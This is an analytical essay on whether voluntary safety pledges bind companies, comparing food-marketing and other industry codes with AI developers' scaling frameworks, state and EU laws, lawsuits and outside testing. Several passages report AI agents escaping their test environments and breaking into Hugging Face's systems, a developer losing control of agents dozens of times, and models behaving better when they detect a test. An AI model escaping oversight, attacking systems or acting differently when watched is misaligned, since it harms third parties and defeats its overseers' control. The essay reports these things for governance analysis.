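The best evidence that it did comes from 2011. In 2009, Congress had told the Federal Trade Commission, the Food and Drug Administration, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the Department of Agriculture to recommend standards for food marketed to children. In April 2011, the agencies proposed nutrition principles for marketing to anyone aged 2 to 17. Companies could have ignored the principles, but critics would have had an official standard to judge the companies by. CFBAI announced its uniform criteria eleven weeks later.

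Food companies lobbied hard against the proposal. In December 2011 Congress required the agencies to study its costs and benefits before finalizing it, and they never did finalize it. The table lists the main revisions to the pledges alongside outside events at the time.

| Outside events | Revision |
|---|---|
| World Health Organization recommendations on food marketing, 2010 | EU Pledge lowers its threshold to 35 percent, 2012 |
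| Proposal by four US agencies, April 2011 | CFBAI announces uniform criteria, July 2011 |
| Congress stalls the proposal, December 2011 | CFBAI's uniform criteria take effect anyway, end of 2013 |
| New US dietary guidelines and nutrition label, 2016 | CFBAI tightens its criteria, 2020 |
| EU directive asks governments to encourage effective codes, 2018 | EU Pledge raises its age limit and lowers its threshold, 2022 |

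The 2011 revision fits the forestalling model quite well. The companies acted while the proposal was pending, and they offered less than the agencies wanted, since members could still advertise many products that exceeded the agencies' limits. But companies had known since 2009 that a proposal was coming, and uniform criteria may already have been in preparation, so the eleven-week gap is weaker evidence than it seems.

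The model fits less well after 2011, because it predicts that companies will loosen their pledges when the threat of regulation recedes, but these companies tightened theirs. One reason may be that they had already changed their recipes to meet the uniform criteria and had nothing to gain from changing them back. Canadian members adopted similar criteria without an equivalent government proposal, probably because many of them were branches of companies that had just done so in the United States.

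The promises were also becoming easier to keep. Children were watching less television, and by 2024 most CFBAI participants directed no food advertising to children at all. A company that has stopped advertising to children loses nothing when the criteria become stricter. Judging by the dates, the threat of regulation probably prompted the most important revision, but it cannot explain why companies kept tightening the terms after the threat had gone.

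For AI developers, by contrast, pledges have become harder to keep. Keeping a promise to stop at a danger threshold required almost no sacrifice in 2023, when models were far below it. It becomes difficult only as models approach the threshold, which is also when the promise would begin to protect anyone.

### Anthropic's policy, version by version

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but Anthropic had already changed several of the terms that determined what this commitment required.

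The first version of Anthropic's policy called for a full round of safety tests every three months. In its record of revisions, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had finished one round three days late and that some tests were not designed to establish the numerical safety margin the policy specified. That margin was meant to ensure that the company would notice a model approaching a dangerous ability well before the model acquired it. Version 2.0, from October 2024, extended the interval to six months and dropped the numerical margin.

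Anthropic argued that the short interval had led its teams to test often rather than well, and that nobody could yet predict the margin with confidence. Both reasons are plausible, and a three-day delay probably endangered no one. But the revision also removed two requirements that the company had just failed to meet. Anyone who compared Anthropic's conduct only with the latest text would have missed both failures.

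Anthropic also narrowed a rule shortly before it took effect. On May 14, 2025, it removed the requirement to stop sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees, from stealing a model from its ASL-3 security standard, which covers models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons. Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated ASL-3 protections. Anthropic reasoned that the danger came mainly from large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards, and that few employees were capable of stealing one. This reasoning may be right, but a company under pressure to release a model also has an interest in believing it.

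Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, replaced the policy's central promise. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, called it the policy's most significant update yet. The new text separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends that any developer of very dangerous models make a strong case that the risks are contained. But in the July revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

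| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models without adequate safeguards | No training or release | Anthropic must delay only in two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
| Safeguards for future models | Lists of required controls | A strong argument that the risk is contained |
| Public reporting | Reports on a model's abilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months, including some models used only inside the company |
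| Outside review | Expert input on the company's assessments | A published review if the report covers highly capable models and leaves out important information |

The two situations in the first row arise only when Anthropic has a "highly capable" model or is about to develop one. Roughly, this is a model that could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost or help to double the pace of AI progress. In the first situation, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay development until it can show that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risk is contained, and it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. Neither situation need apply if one competitor has such a model but cannot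 show that the risk is contained.

Anthropic could always revise the policy, and earlier versions already said that it might lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without comparable ones. The 2026 version made that exception the general rule, although many outsiders had understood the earlier policy as a firm promise to stop.

Later revisions tightened some commitments and loosened others. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it narrowed the definition of a highly capable model. The company will not consider the threshold crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress constant. It explained that the threshold should identify the start of runaway improvement, and that constant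 progress would not qualify.

Anthropic may soon have to decide whether its conditional promises apply under this definition. In autumn 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the research, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The estimate does not show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because the policy compares progress in overall capability with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed significantly.

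### The other three frameworks

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if safeguards reduced its risk to "medium" or below. The April 2025 version dropped the two lowest risk levels and kept "High" and "Critical", each of which requires a response. It also removed persuasion from the main risks to measure. OpenAI added that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

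OpenAI attached conditions to this clause. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, then announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at "a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that critics still objected to the clause. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the time, objected instead that the text was too vague about how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked, and for that reason did not consider it much of a commitment.

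In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the Critical level for hacking. The 2025 text of its framework called for halting development of a Critical model until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. The company paused some work and slowed the model down (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). Eleven days later, it was rewriting the framework and adding monitoring that increased its computing costs by about 20 percent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold and would need stronger safeguards.

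This is some of the best evidence that a safety framework can slow a developer down, but it does not show how much the written promise contributed. OpenAI's models had recently broken into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited both that incident and the Astra results as reasons for concern. A company in that position might have slowed down even without a framework.

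In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind said it would pause development or release, or take other precautions, if a model approached a danger threshold before safeguards were ready. In February 2025 it added that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta promised in its first framework, published the same month, to stop developing a model that posed a critical risk, but it counted only risks that the model would "uniquely" enable. If a rival's model already gave people the same dangerous ability, Meta's could fall below the threshold without becoming any safer.

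The Future of Life Institute concluded in its 2026 index that all four developers had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers thought this had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Anyone can check this finding against the published texts, which differ in their terms. OpenAI's 2025 clause allows the company to adjust its safeguards after a rival's release but requires a public explanation. Anthropic's text requires a delay only if the company has good evidence about its competitors.

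### What the developers added

The same revisions broadened the frameworks. Google DeepMind added manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) and models used inside the company. Meta added provisions on loss of control. Promises about public release do not cover internal use, but Anthropic now has to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has already analyzed.

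Anthropic also introduced a public "roadmap" of safety goals. The policy describes these as "not hard commitments", although the company says it will grade its own progress and try not to lower a goal just because it is falling short. One goal was to build an internal system that could get around the company's safeguards against chemical and biological misuse at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) recorded that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. A specific, dated goal can evidently guide a company's work even if the company does not call it binding, although this one didn't require Anthropic to give up a product or a lead over competitors.

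Companies made some of the additions in response to law. In 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. The risks it covers include harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion risk OpenAI had demoted in its voluntary framework a year earlier.

These changes make the frameworks stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Developers now promise to examine more dangers and disclose more about them, which makes their decisions easier to criticize. But they have also reserved more freedom to go ahead after finding a danger. Better reports can make up for this only if someone who reads them can persuade or force the company to stop.

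### The argument over pausing alone

Developers defend the conditional wording by pointing out that total risk depends on every company's models. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one careful company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and its influence over the rest of the industry. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

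The argument depends on how close the competitors are and whether they are less careful. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a leader that paused for long would probably lose its lead. It is less clear that a less careful company would take its place. Any developer can claim that its rivals are less careful, but they cannot all be right, so an outside judgment would be more persuasive than a company's own.

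Critics reply that a promise does not constrain a company that can withdraw it whenever it becomes hard to keep. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Other companies had less reason to make a pause pledge if the company best known for one would not keep it.

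The critics are right that the old promise failed at its main purpose, which was to bind the company in advance. But to revise it publicly, Anthropic had to get its board's approval, publish its reasons and accept the bad press, and these burdens may deter smaller or less defensible changes. They also give the company a reason to revise early, before a particular model is at stake, when a retreat looks more like planning than an excuse.

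In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. The company had separately postponed the general release of some new models until it could better detect misuse, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The company's policy does not appear to have required the training delay, though it says that Anthropic remains free to pause.

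The company therefore chose to slow down on its own after dropping its promise to pause unilaterally. ABC News reported that its shares rose 15.9 percent that day. This suggests that investors did not see a short delay as disastrous, although other news may have affected the price. The six-week delay was also much shorter than the open-ended pause the old policy could have required. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay that announced the delay, Amodei still called stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

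The essay also proposed a waiting period before a company uses a much more powerful model to help build the next one. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Amodei suggested perhaps 60 to 90 days for the industry, but Anthropic would try only 14 days on its own. The difference roughly shows how much restraint the company will accept without its rivals.

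### Why a conditional promise can last longer

A simple game shows why a company might keep a conditional promise longer than an unconditional one. Suppose two companies, A and B, both have models near a danger threshold, and each can pause or continue. The table uses invented numbers to show how good each outcome is for each company.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
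| **A continues** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Both companies would prefer a joint pause to a race, because each gets 3 from a joint pause and 1 from a race. But if A promises unconditionally to pause, B gets 3 by pausing and 4 by continuing, so B has a reason to continue. That would leave A with 0, and A could get 1 by abandoning its promise, so it has a reason to back out.

Now suppose A promises to pause only as long as B does. If B continues, A will too, and both will get 1. B can no longer get the 4 that comes from racing against a paused rival, so its best choice is to pause and get 3. If B has made the same promise, A is in the same position. Neither company gains by backing out, even though each cares only about its own result.

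This works only if each company can see what the other is doing. Suppose the numbers are monthly and the pause lasts a year. By keeping its promise, B gets 12 × 3 = 36. If B secretly continues and A finds out after four months, B gets only 4 × 4 + 8 × 1 = 24. If A takes ten months to find out, B gets 10 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 42, which is more than it would get by keeping its promise. B gains from cheating if it can hide it for more than eight months. That threshold would be much lower if B could keep the lead it had gained in secret, as it might if its new model could speed up its own research.

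Food companies could watch their rivals' commercials on television, but AI developers usually cannot see what their rivals are training or how those rivals use their models internally. They can see when a rival releases a model, so OpenAI's 2025 clause, which depends on a release, is easier to apply than Anthropic's conditions. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions have been met.

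The outcome therefore depends heavily on what a company does when it lacks that information. Two developers that promise to pause unless they have evidence that the other is racing will both pause if they have no evidence, but they will both race if they promise to pause only when they have evidence that the other is pausing. Anthropic's second condition is of the latter kind and requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. One competitor that refuses to cooperate, or that nobody can observe, is therefore enough to release Anthropic from this commitment.

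The same difficulty affects the developers' calls for a general pause. By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had expressed support for the option. The Future of Life Institute noted that such a pause would take effect only if companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that outsiders could verify, and that no company had promised to go first. The proposals also did not say what would start or end the pause, or who would decide. Companies could solve part of this problem by agreeing on a common date and test, if antitrust law allows it. OpenAI has proposed common limits of this kind, but *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) noted that OpenAI had not yet said where the first threshold should be or how a company would pass.

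## What the law adds to a pledge

A company that breaks a pledge mostly risks embarrassment, and it can often avoid that by rewriting the pledge first. How much a law can change this depends on which decisions it leaves to the company.

| What the law does | What the company still decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Punishes false public claims | Whether to promise anything, and what | US consumer protection law |
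| Requires companies to publish and follow their own rules | What the rules are | California's SB 53 |
| Accepts adherence to a code as a way to show compliance | Whether to use the code or show compliance another way | The EU's AI Act |
| Sets the rules itself | How to comply | Britain's food advertising restrictions |

The law against false claims already applies to most pledges. In 2011 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises to users, which no law had required it to make. Facebook settled, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the settlement.

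As a side effect, this kind of law gives lawyers a reason to recommend vague wording, because prosecutors can test a precise promise, whereas a company that promises nothing has made no false claim. A law that requires every company to publish rules prevents companies from staying silent, but they can still write lenient rules.

### When companies keep a promise to police themselves

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied how the legal environment affects whether companies' commitments to police themselves lead to better compliance. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. Some of these facilities had made such commitments under a federal program that reduced penalties for companies that found, reported and corrected their own violations.

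Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and also if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement that deters violations.

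The findings on surveillance and threats need not conflict. Frequent inspections make it risky for any company to neglect its promise, so a company that spends money on compliance is less likely to lose out to a careless rival. A threat, however, can get a signature from managers who have no interest in doing the work. Regulators may also have threatened the companies they trusted least, in which case the threat itself may have done no harm.

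Many food companies and AI developers made their pledges under public pressure or the threat of a law, and no government inspector regularly checked whether they kept them. On this evidence, such pledges are less likely to succeed. The comparison is imperfect, however, because inspectors could enforce the Clean Air Act's legal limits at every facility, whether or not it had made a pledge, and few comparable limits exist for AI.

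### Britain's food advertising law

In Britain, Parliament now makes many of the decisions about food advertising that companies used to make. Since January 5, 2026, the law has barred companies from advertising identifiable "less healthy" food and drink on television or on-demand services between 5:30 a.m. and 9 p.m., or in paid online media at any time. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) lists several exemptions, including those for small and medium-sized companies and for media such as radio, newspapers and posters.

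Britain's new rules apply whether or not a program is aimed at children, unlike its earlier restrictions. A chocolate commercial at 7 p.m. is now illegal during either a cartoon or a quiz show. The 9 p.m. cutoff still leaves a gap, since children's peak viewing can last until 10 p.m. or later.

The exemption for brand advertising may be a larger gap. A company can still advertise its name or a range of products if the advertisement does not identify a specific less healthy product. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the exemption does not cover advertisements with a character linked to a specific less healthy product, but characters associated only with a company or a product range are not restricted. The food pledges also exempted companies' own mascots. If a mascot makes children want a company's sweets, a law that allows the mascot will reduce how often children see the sweets advertised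 more than it reduces how much they want them.

The government planned to start the restrictions in January 2023, then postponed them to October 2025 and again to January 2026, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The last delay gave officials time to clarify the brand exemption. Advertisers and broadcasters promised to follow the rules from October 1, 2025 anyway, so for three months the same restrictions applied as a voluntary pledge.

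Nobody could enforce the rules in that period. A House of Lords committee considered the promise unenforceable (Taylor Wessing, 2026), and the advertising regulator said it would not investigate complaints about advertisements that ran before January 5 (Mondaq). The Advertising Association, the industry's trade body, nevertheless reported "strong compliance" in *AA Comment on Less Healthy Food Advertising Restrictions Take Legal Effect*.

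This is an industry's judgment of itself and does not measure how much advertising children saw. Even if accurate, it is weak evidence that pledges work without legal backing, because companies had known for years that the restrictions were coming, and few would have wanted to design a Christmas campaign they could not repeat in January. To measure the law's own effect, researchers would need to count all the food advertising children see, including brand advertisements and those in exempt media.

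### California makes companies follow their own frameworks

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, but its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new frontier model when they release it. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about their compliance with their frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

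The law makes it harder to abandon a promise quietly. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. But a company that expects to miss one of its own requirements can remove the requirement first, publish its reasons and release the model legally. One critic, in Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026), described the law as requiring companies only to adopt a "safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

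*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents the law more favorably, as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Companies have most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices and gives government bodies a role in checking their claims. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Both descriptions are fair, because the state can investigate a company but does not routinely inspect its work. Routine inspection is the kind of scrutiny that made a difference in Short and Toffel's study.

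Much of what the state receives is also confidential. Large developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or sooner if someone is in imminent danger, and must regularly send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. There are good reasons to keep some of them secret, such as not helping hackers, but the exemption prevents outside researchers from using the reports to check a company's promises.

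The first prominent allegation of a breach came in February 2026, when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. The company had rated the model's hacking ability as high. It argued that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that the framework's wording on this was ambiguous. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny an investigation.

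Under a purely voluntary framework, an argument like this has no legal consequences. SB 53 lets a court decide what the company's words required, and it also gives the company a reason to choose less demanding words next time.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act follows California's approach, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and higher penalties for repeat violations. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The EU's system covers more companies and allows much larger fines.

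| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main safety duties apply to | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Providers of general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks, whatever their revenue |
| Starting date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
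| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A signatory of the EU Code can cite its adherence as evidence that it meets its duties under the AI Act. It sends the European Commission's AI Office its safety framework, along with reports on its most capable models. A company that has not signed, such as Meta, must show its compliance another way, and the Commission has warned that it may ask such companies for more information. The Commission can also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when setting a fine.

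Because the Act also binds companies that haven't signed the Code, a company gains little by leaving it, and careful companies have some protection from less careful rivals. But the value of adherence as evidence of a company's conduct depends on the Code's terms and the AI Office's checks. If officials accept a well-written framework without examining what the company does, the legal backing will add little.

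The maximum penalties in California and the EU also differ enough to affect whether breaking a rule is profitable. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would earn an extra $20 million by releasing a model before finishing the tests it promised, and has a 1 in 4 chance of being caught. A $1 million fine in California would have an expected cost of $250,000, too little to deter a company that cared only about profit. The EU's maximum fine would be $300 million, with an expected cost of $75 million. In practice, the difference may be smaller, because regulators rarely impose the maximum and California could allege several violations.

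### The lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack

According to Mission Local, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face fell below SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident, even though about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the state laws generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss, before an event counts as a critical safety incident. They also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade its controls. A large break-in that injures nobody can therefore fall outside both categories.

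The EU Code's reporting rules cover serious cybersecurity breaches, whether or not anyone is hurt. It is less clear how the rules would apply to an unreleased experimental model.

California sued OpenAI anyway, on November 16, 2026, under older laws. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. The office alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models in secure environments under constant oversight, when it had removed safeguards, missed signs that agents had escaped and failed to follow its internal policies. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

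*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state wants a court order requiring OpenAI to stop the harm, repayment of improper gains, and $2,500 for each violation. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 100,000 misled customers separately, the penalty would be $250 million.

The unfair competition claim shows how a voluntary safety promise can have legal force. The nuisance claim does not depend on a promise, so OpenAI could be liable for endangering the public even if it had said nothing about its testing. No court has yet ruled on either claim. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that the suit singled it out for a problem facing "every major AI lab". Even if true, this would not answer an allegation that the company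 misled people about its own safeguards.

The investigation has already produced information that a pledge did not. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state complains that OpenAI otherwise answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and heavily edited documents. But a prosecutor can ask a court to compel a fuller answer, while researchers who score voluntary commitments can only record that they found no evidence.

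In an earlier lawsuit, filed on September 29, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, a claim that does not depend on whether the company broke a promise. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the group relies on a new state law that bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". If the nonprofit wins, developers will have a reason to contain their agents regardless of what their frameworks require.

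### Three bills in Congress

As of December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major bills on frontier AI, and none had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) found in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Who would test models | Main difference |
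|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators working inside companies | Binding standards, liability for models' unintended actions, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act would change the most. Evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, as well as before release, so the Act would apply to conduct that promises about public release do not cover. It is the only one of the three with a Republican backer. However, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, and developers could release several generations of models in that time.

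None of the bills would override stronger state laws. In June, by contrast, a draft by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Replacing SB 53 with a weak federal law could have left companies with fewer duties. Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

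The September 2026 Joint Commitment did not stop these proposals, so if it was meant to forestall legislation, it has failed so far. It may still affect their chances of passing. Opponents can cite the auditors that companies are due to hire by December 31 as a reason to wait, while supporters can argue that a law would only require what responsible companies have already accepted. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which improves the prospects for a bill, but President Trump opposed federal legislation when he announced the commitment and could veto any bill that passes.

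### Industry bodies that can punish their members

Governments can also leave much of the supervision to an industry body while making sure companies cannot ignore it. The best-known success is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities founded in 1979, months after a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Every company that operates a commercial nuclear plant in the United States is a member.

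INPO sends teams of its own staff and engineers from other utilities to inspect each plant, usually about every two years. They watch operators at work, examine equipment and records, and give the plant a rating. INPO shares the ratings with the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face peers who know its rating. A poor rating can also raise a plant's insurance premiums.

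The shutdown of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how this pressure could work alongside a regulator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) closed the plant in 1987 after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO had criticized the plant for years without getting enough improvement. After the shutdown, it told the owner's board that the company's management was at fault, and the top executives left in 1988. INPO could recommend changes, but its criticism had much more influence once the regulator had closed the plant.

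INPO's reputation rests largely on the improvement in American plants after 1979, including a steep fall in emergency reactor shutdowns. The NRC also tightened its rules in those years, so INPO does not deserve all the credit. But it had several advantages over the food pledges and Responsible Care. It inspected plant operations, its standards concerned safety directly, and no operator could stay out. Utilities mostly did not compete for customers, so they could share lessons without helping a rival. They also knew that another accident anywhere could turn the public against every reactor, hence the title of Joseph Rees's 1994 history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*.

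AI developers may share some of that fear, since a disaster caused by one company's model could bring strict rules for them all. But they compete intensely, and an engineer from one developer who inspected another's models would learn valuable trade secrets. INPO also keeps its plant ratings confidential, which may make operators more candid but leaves the public relying on the NRC to act if the industry does not.

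The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokerage firms, has more formal powers. Firms that sell securities to the public must generally join, so a brokerage cannot escape its rules by resigning. FINRA writes rules, examines members, and can fine them or bar people from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees FINRA, approves most of its rules and hears appeals, so the members cannot quietly abolish its powers as the cigarette manufacturers did with their code's administrator.

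FINRA's record also shows that mandatory membership does not eliminate gaps in coverage. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm for years without uncovering his fraud. He ran the fraud through an investment advisory business, which FINRA said was outside its authority. But a review that FINRA commissioned found that its examiners had missed chances to investigate.

In 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for AI modeled on FINRA. The comparison is useful mainly for identifying the powers such a body would need. If developers could decline to join, or quit after an unfavorable finding, the body would be more like the secretariat of a voluntary pledge than like FINRA. Congress would probably have to make membership compulsory and give a federal agency authority over the rules. The agency would also need enough experts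 of its own to notice if the body's members had written the rules too leniently.

### Antitrust law and promises to slow down

Antitrust law can make some joint promises risky. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If two AI developers agree to delay their next models, customers wait longer for better products and neither company has to worry that the other will get ahead. A safety pause may be intended to have these effects, but they resemble the effects of a cartel.

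A good motive is not necessarily a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe structures. Agreements among competitors to hold back can also make the public less safe. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American car manufacturers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled without admitting it. Courts therefore have reason to be suspicious when competitors claim they agreed to slow down for everyone's benefit.

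The law generally allows a company to pause on its own, as Anthropic did in November 2026. It is harder to apply when each company makes its pause depend on what the others do. Such conditions can help a promise last, but they make separate promises look more like an agreement, particularly if executives have discussed the terms. Companies take less legal risk when they work together on tests or share information about dangers, though they must still avoid exchanging details such as prices and release plans.

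On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, the subscribers allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Public statements alone are usually weak evidence of an agreement, since executives may support the same policy for their own reasons. But the suit gives companies a reason to be careful about coordinating, even if the defendants eventually win.

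Developers disagree about how much of an obstacle antitrust law is to cooperation on safety. Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies discuss safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue in November, most who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

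The government could issue guidance on which kinds of cooperation it is unlikely to challenge, but customers could still sue, as the subscribers did. An exemption could prevent such suits, but companies might use it to protect themselves from competition, especially if they could decide what counted as a safety measure. Congress could reduce that risk by limiting the exemption to specific measures and requiring an agency to approve them.

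Congress could also set the limits itself. Under the SAFE AI Act, for example, a federal agency could require developers to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within stated bounds. Companies could obey such an order without agreeing with one another to slow down, and developers that had refused to sign a pledge would have to obey it too.

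## How outsiders can check AI commitments

A court or regulator can act on a broken promise only after someone discovers that it was broken. Some promises by AI developers are easy to check, such as a promise to publish a safety framework by a certain date. Many others concern tests, employees and computers that outsiders cannot see without the company's permission.

### What a checker needs to see

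| Subject of the promise | Who can check it | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents and dates | Anyone | Saved, dated copies of each version |
| A model's behavior | Anyone who can use the model | Results of repeated tests that others can run again |
| Testing before release, and use inside the company | People with access to internal records | Dated test results, and logs of when staff began using the model and how the company monitored it |
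| Security and training decisions | People with deep access to systems and staff | Attempted break-ins, lists of who can copy the model, computing records, and interviews with the people who decided |

A model's rare failures take a lot of testing to find. Suppose a developer promises that its model will never explain how to make a certain poison, but the model does so once in every 1,000 attempts. A tester who makes 100 attempts has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing a failure. For a 95 percent chance, the tester needs about 3,000 attempts. Even then, the result applies only to the version tested, and some models behave better when they detect a test.

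Outside groups have tested early versions of OpenAI's models before release since GPT-4. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, does not consider testing shortly before release enough. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do serious harm while only employees are using it. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place the model runs. The problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so tests of a finished model could not have caught it.

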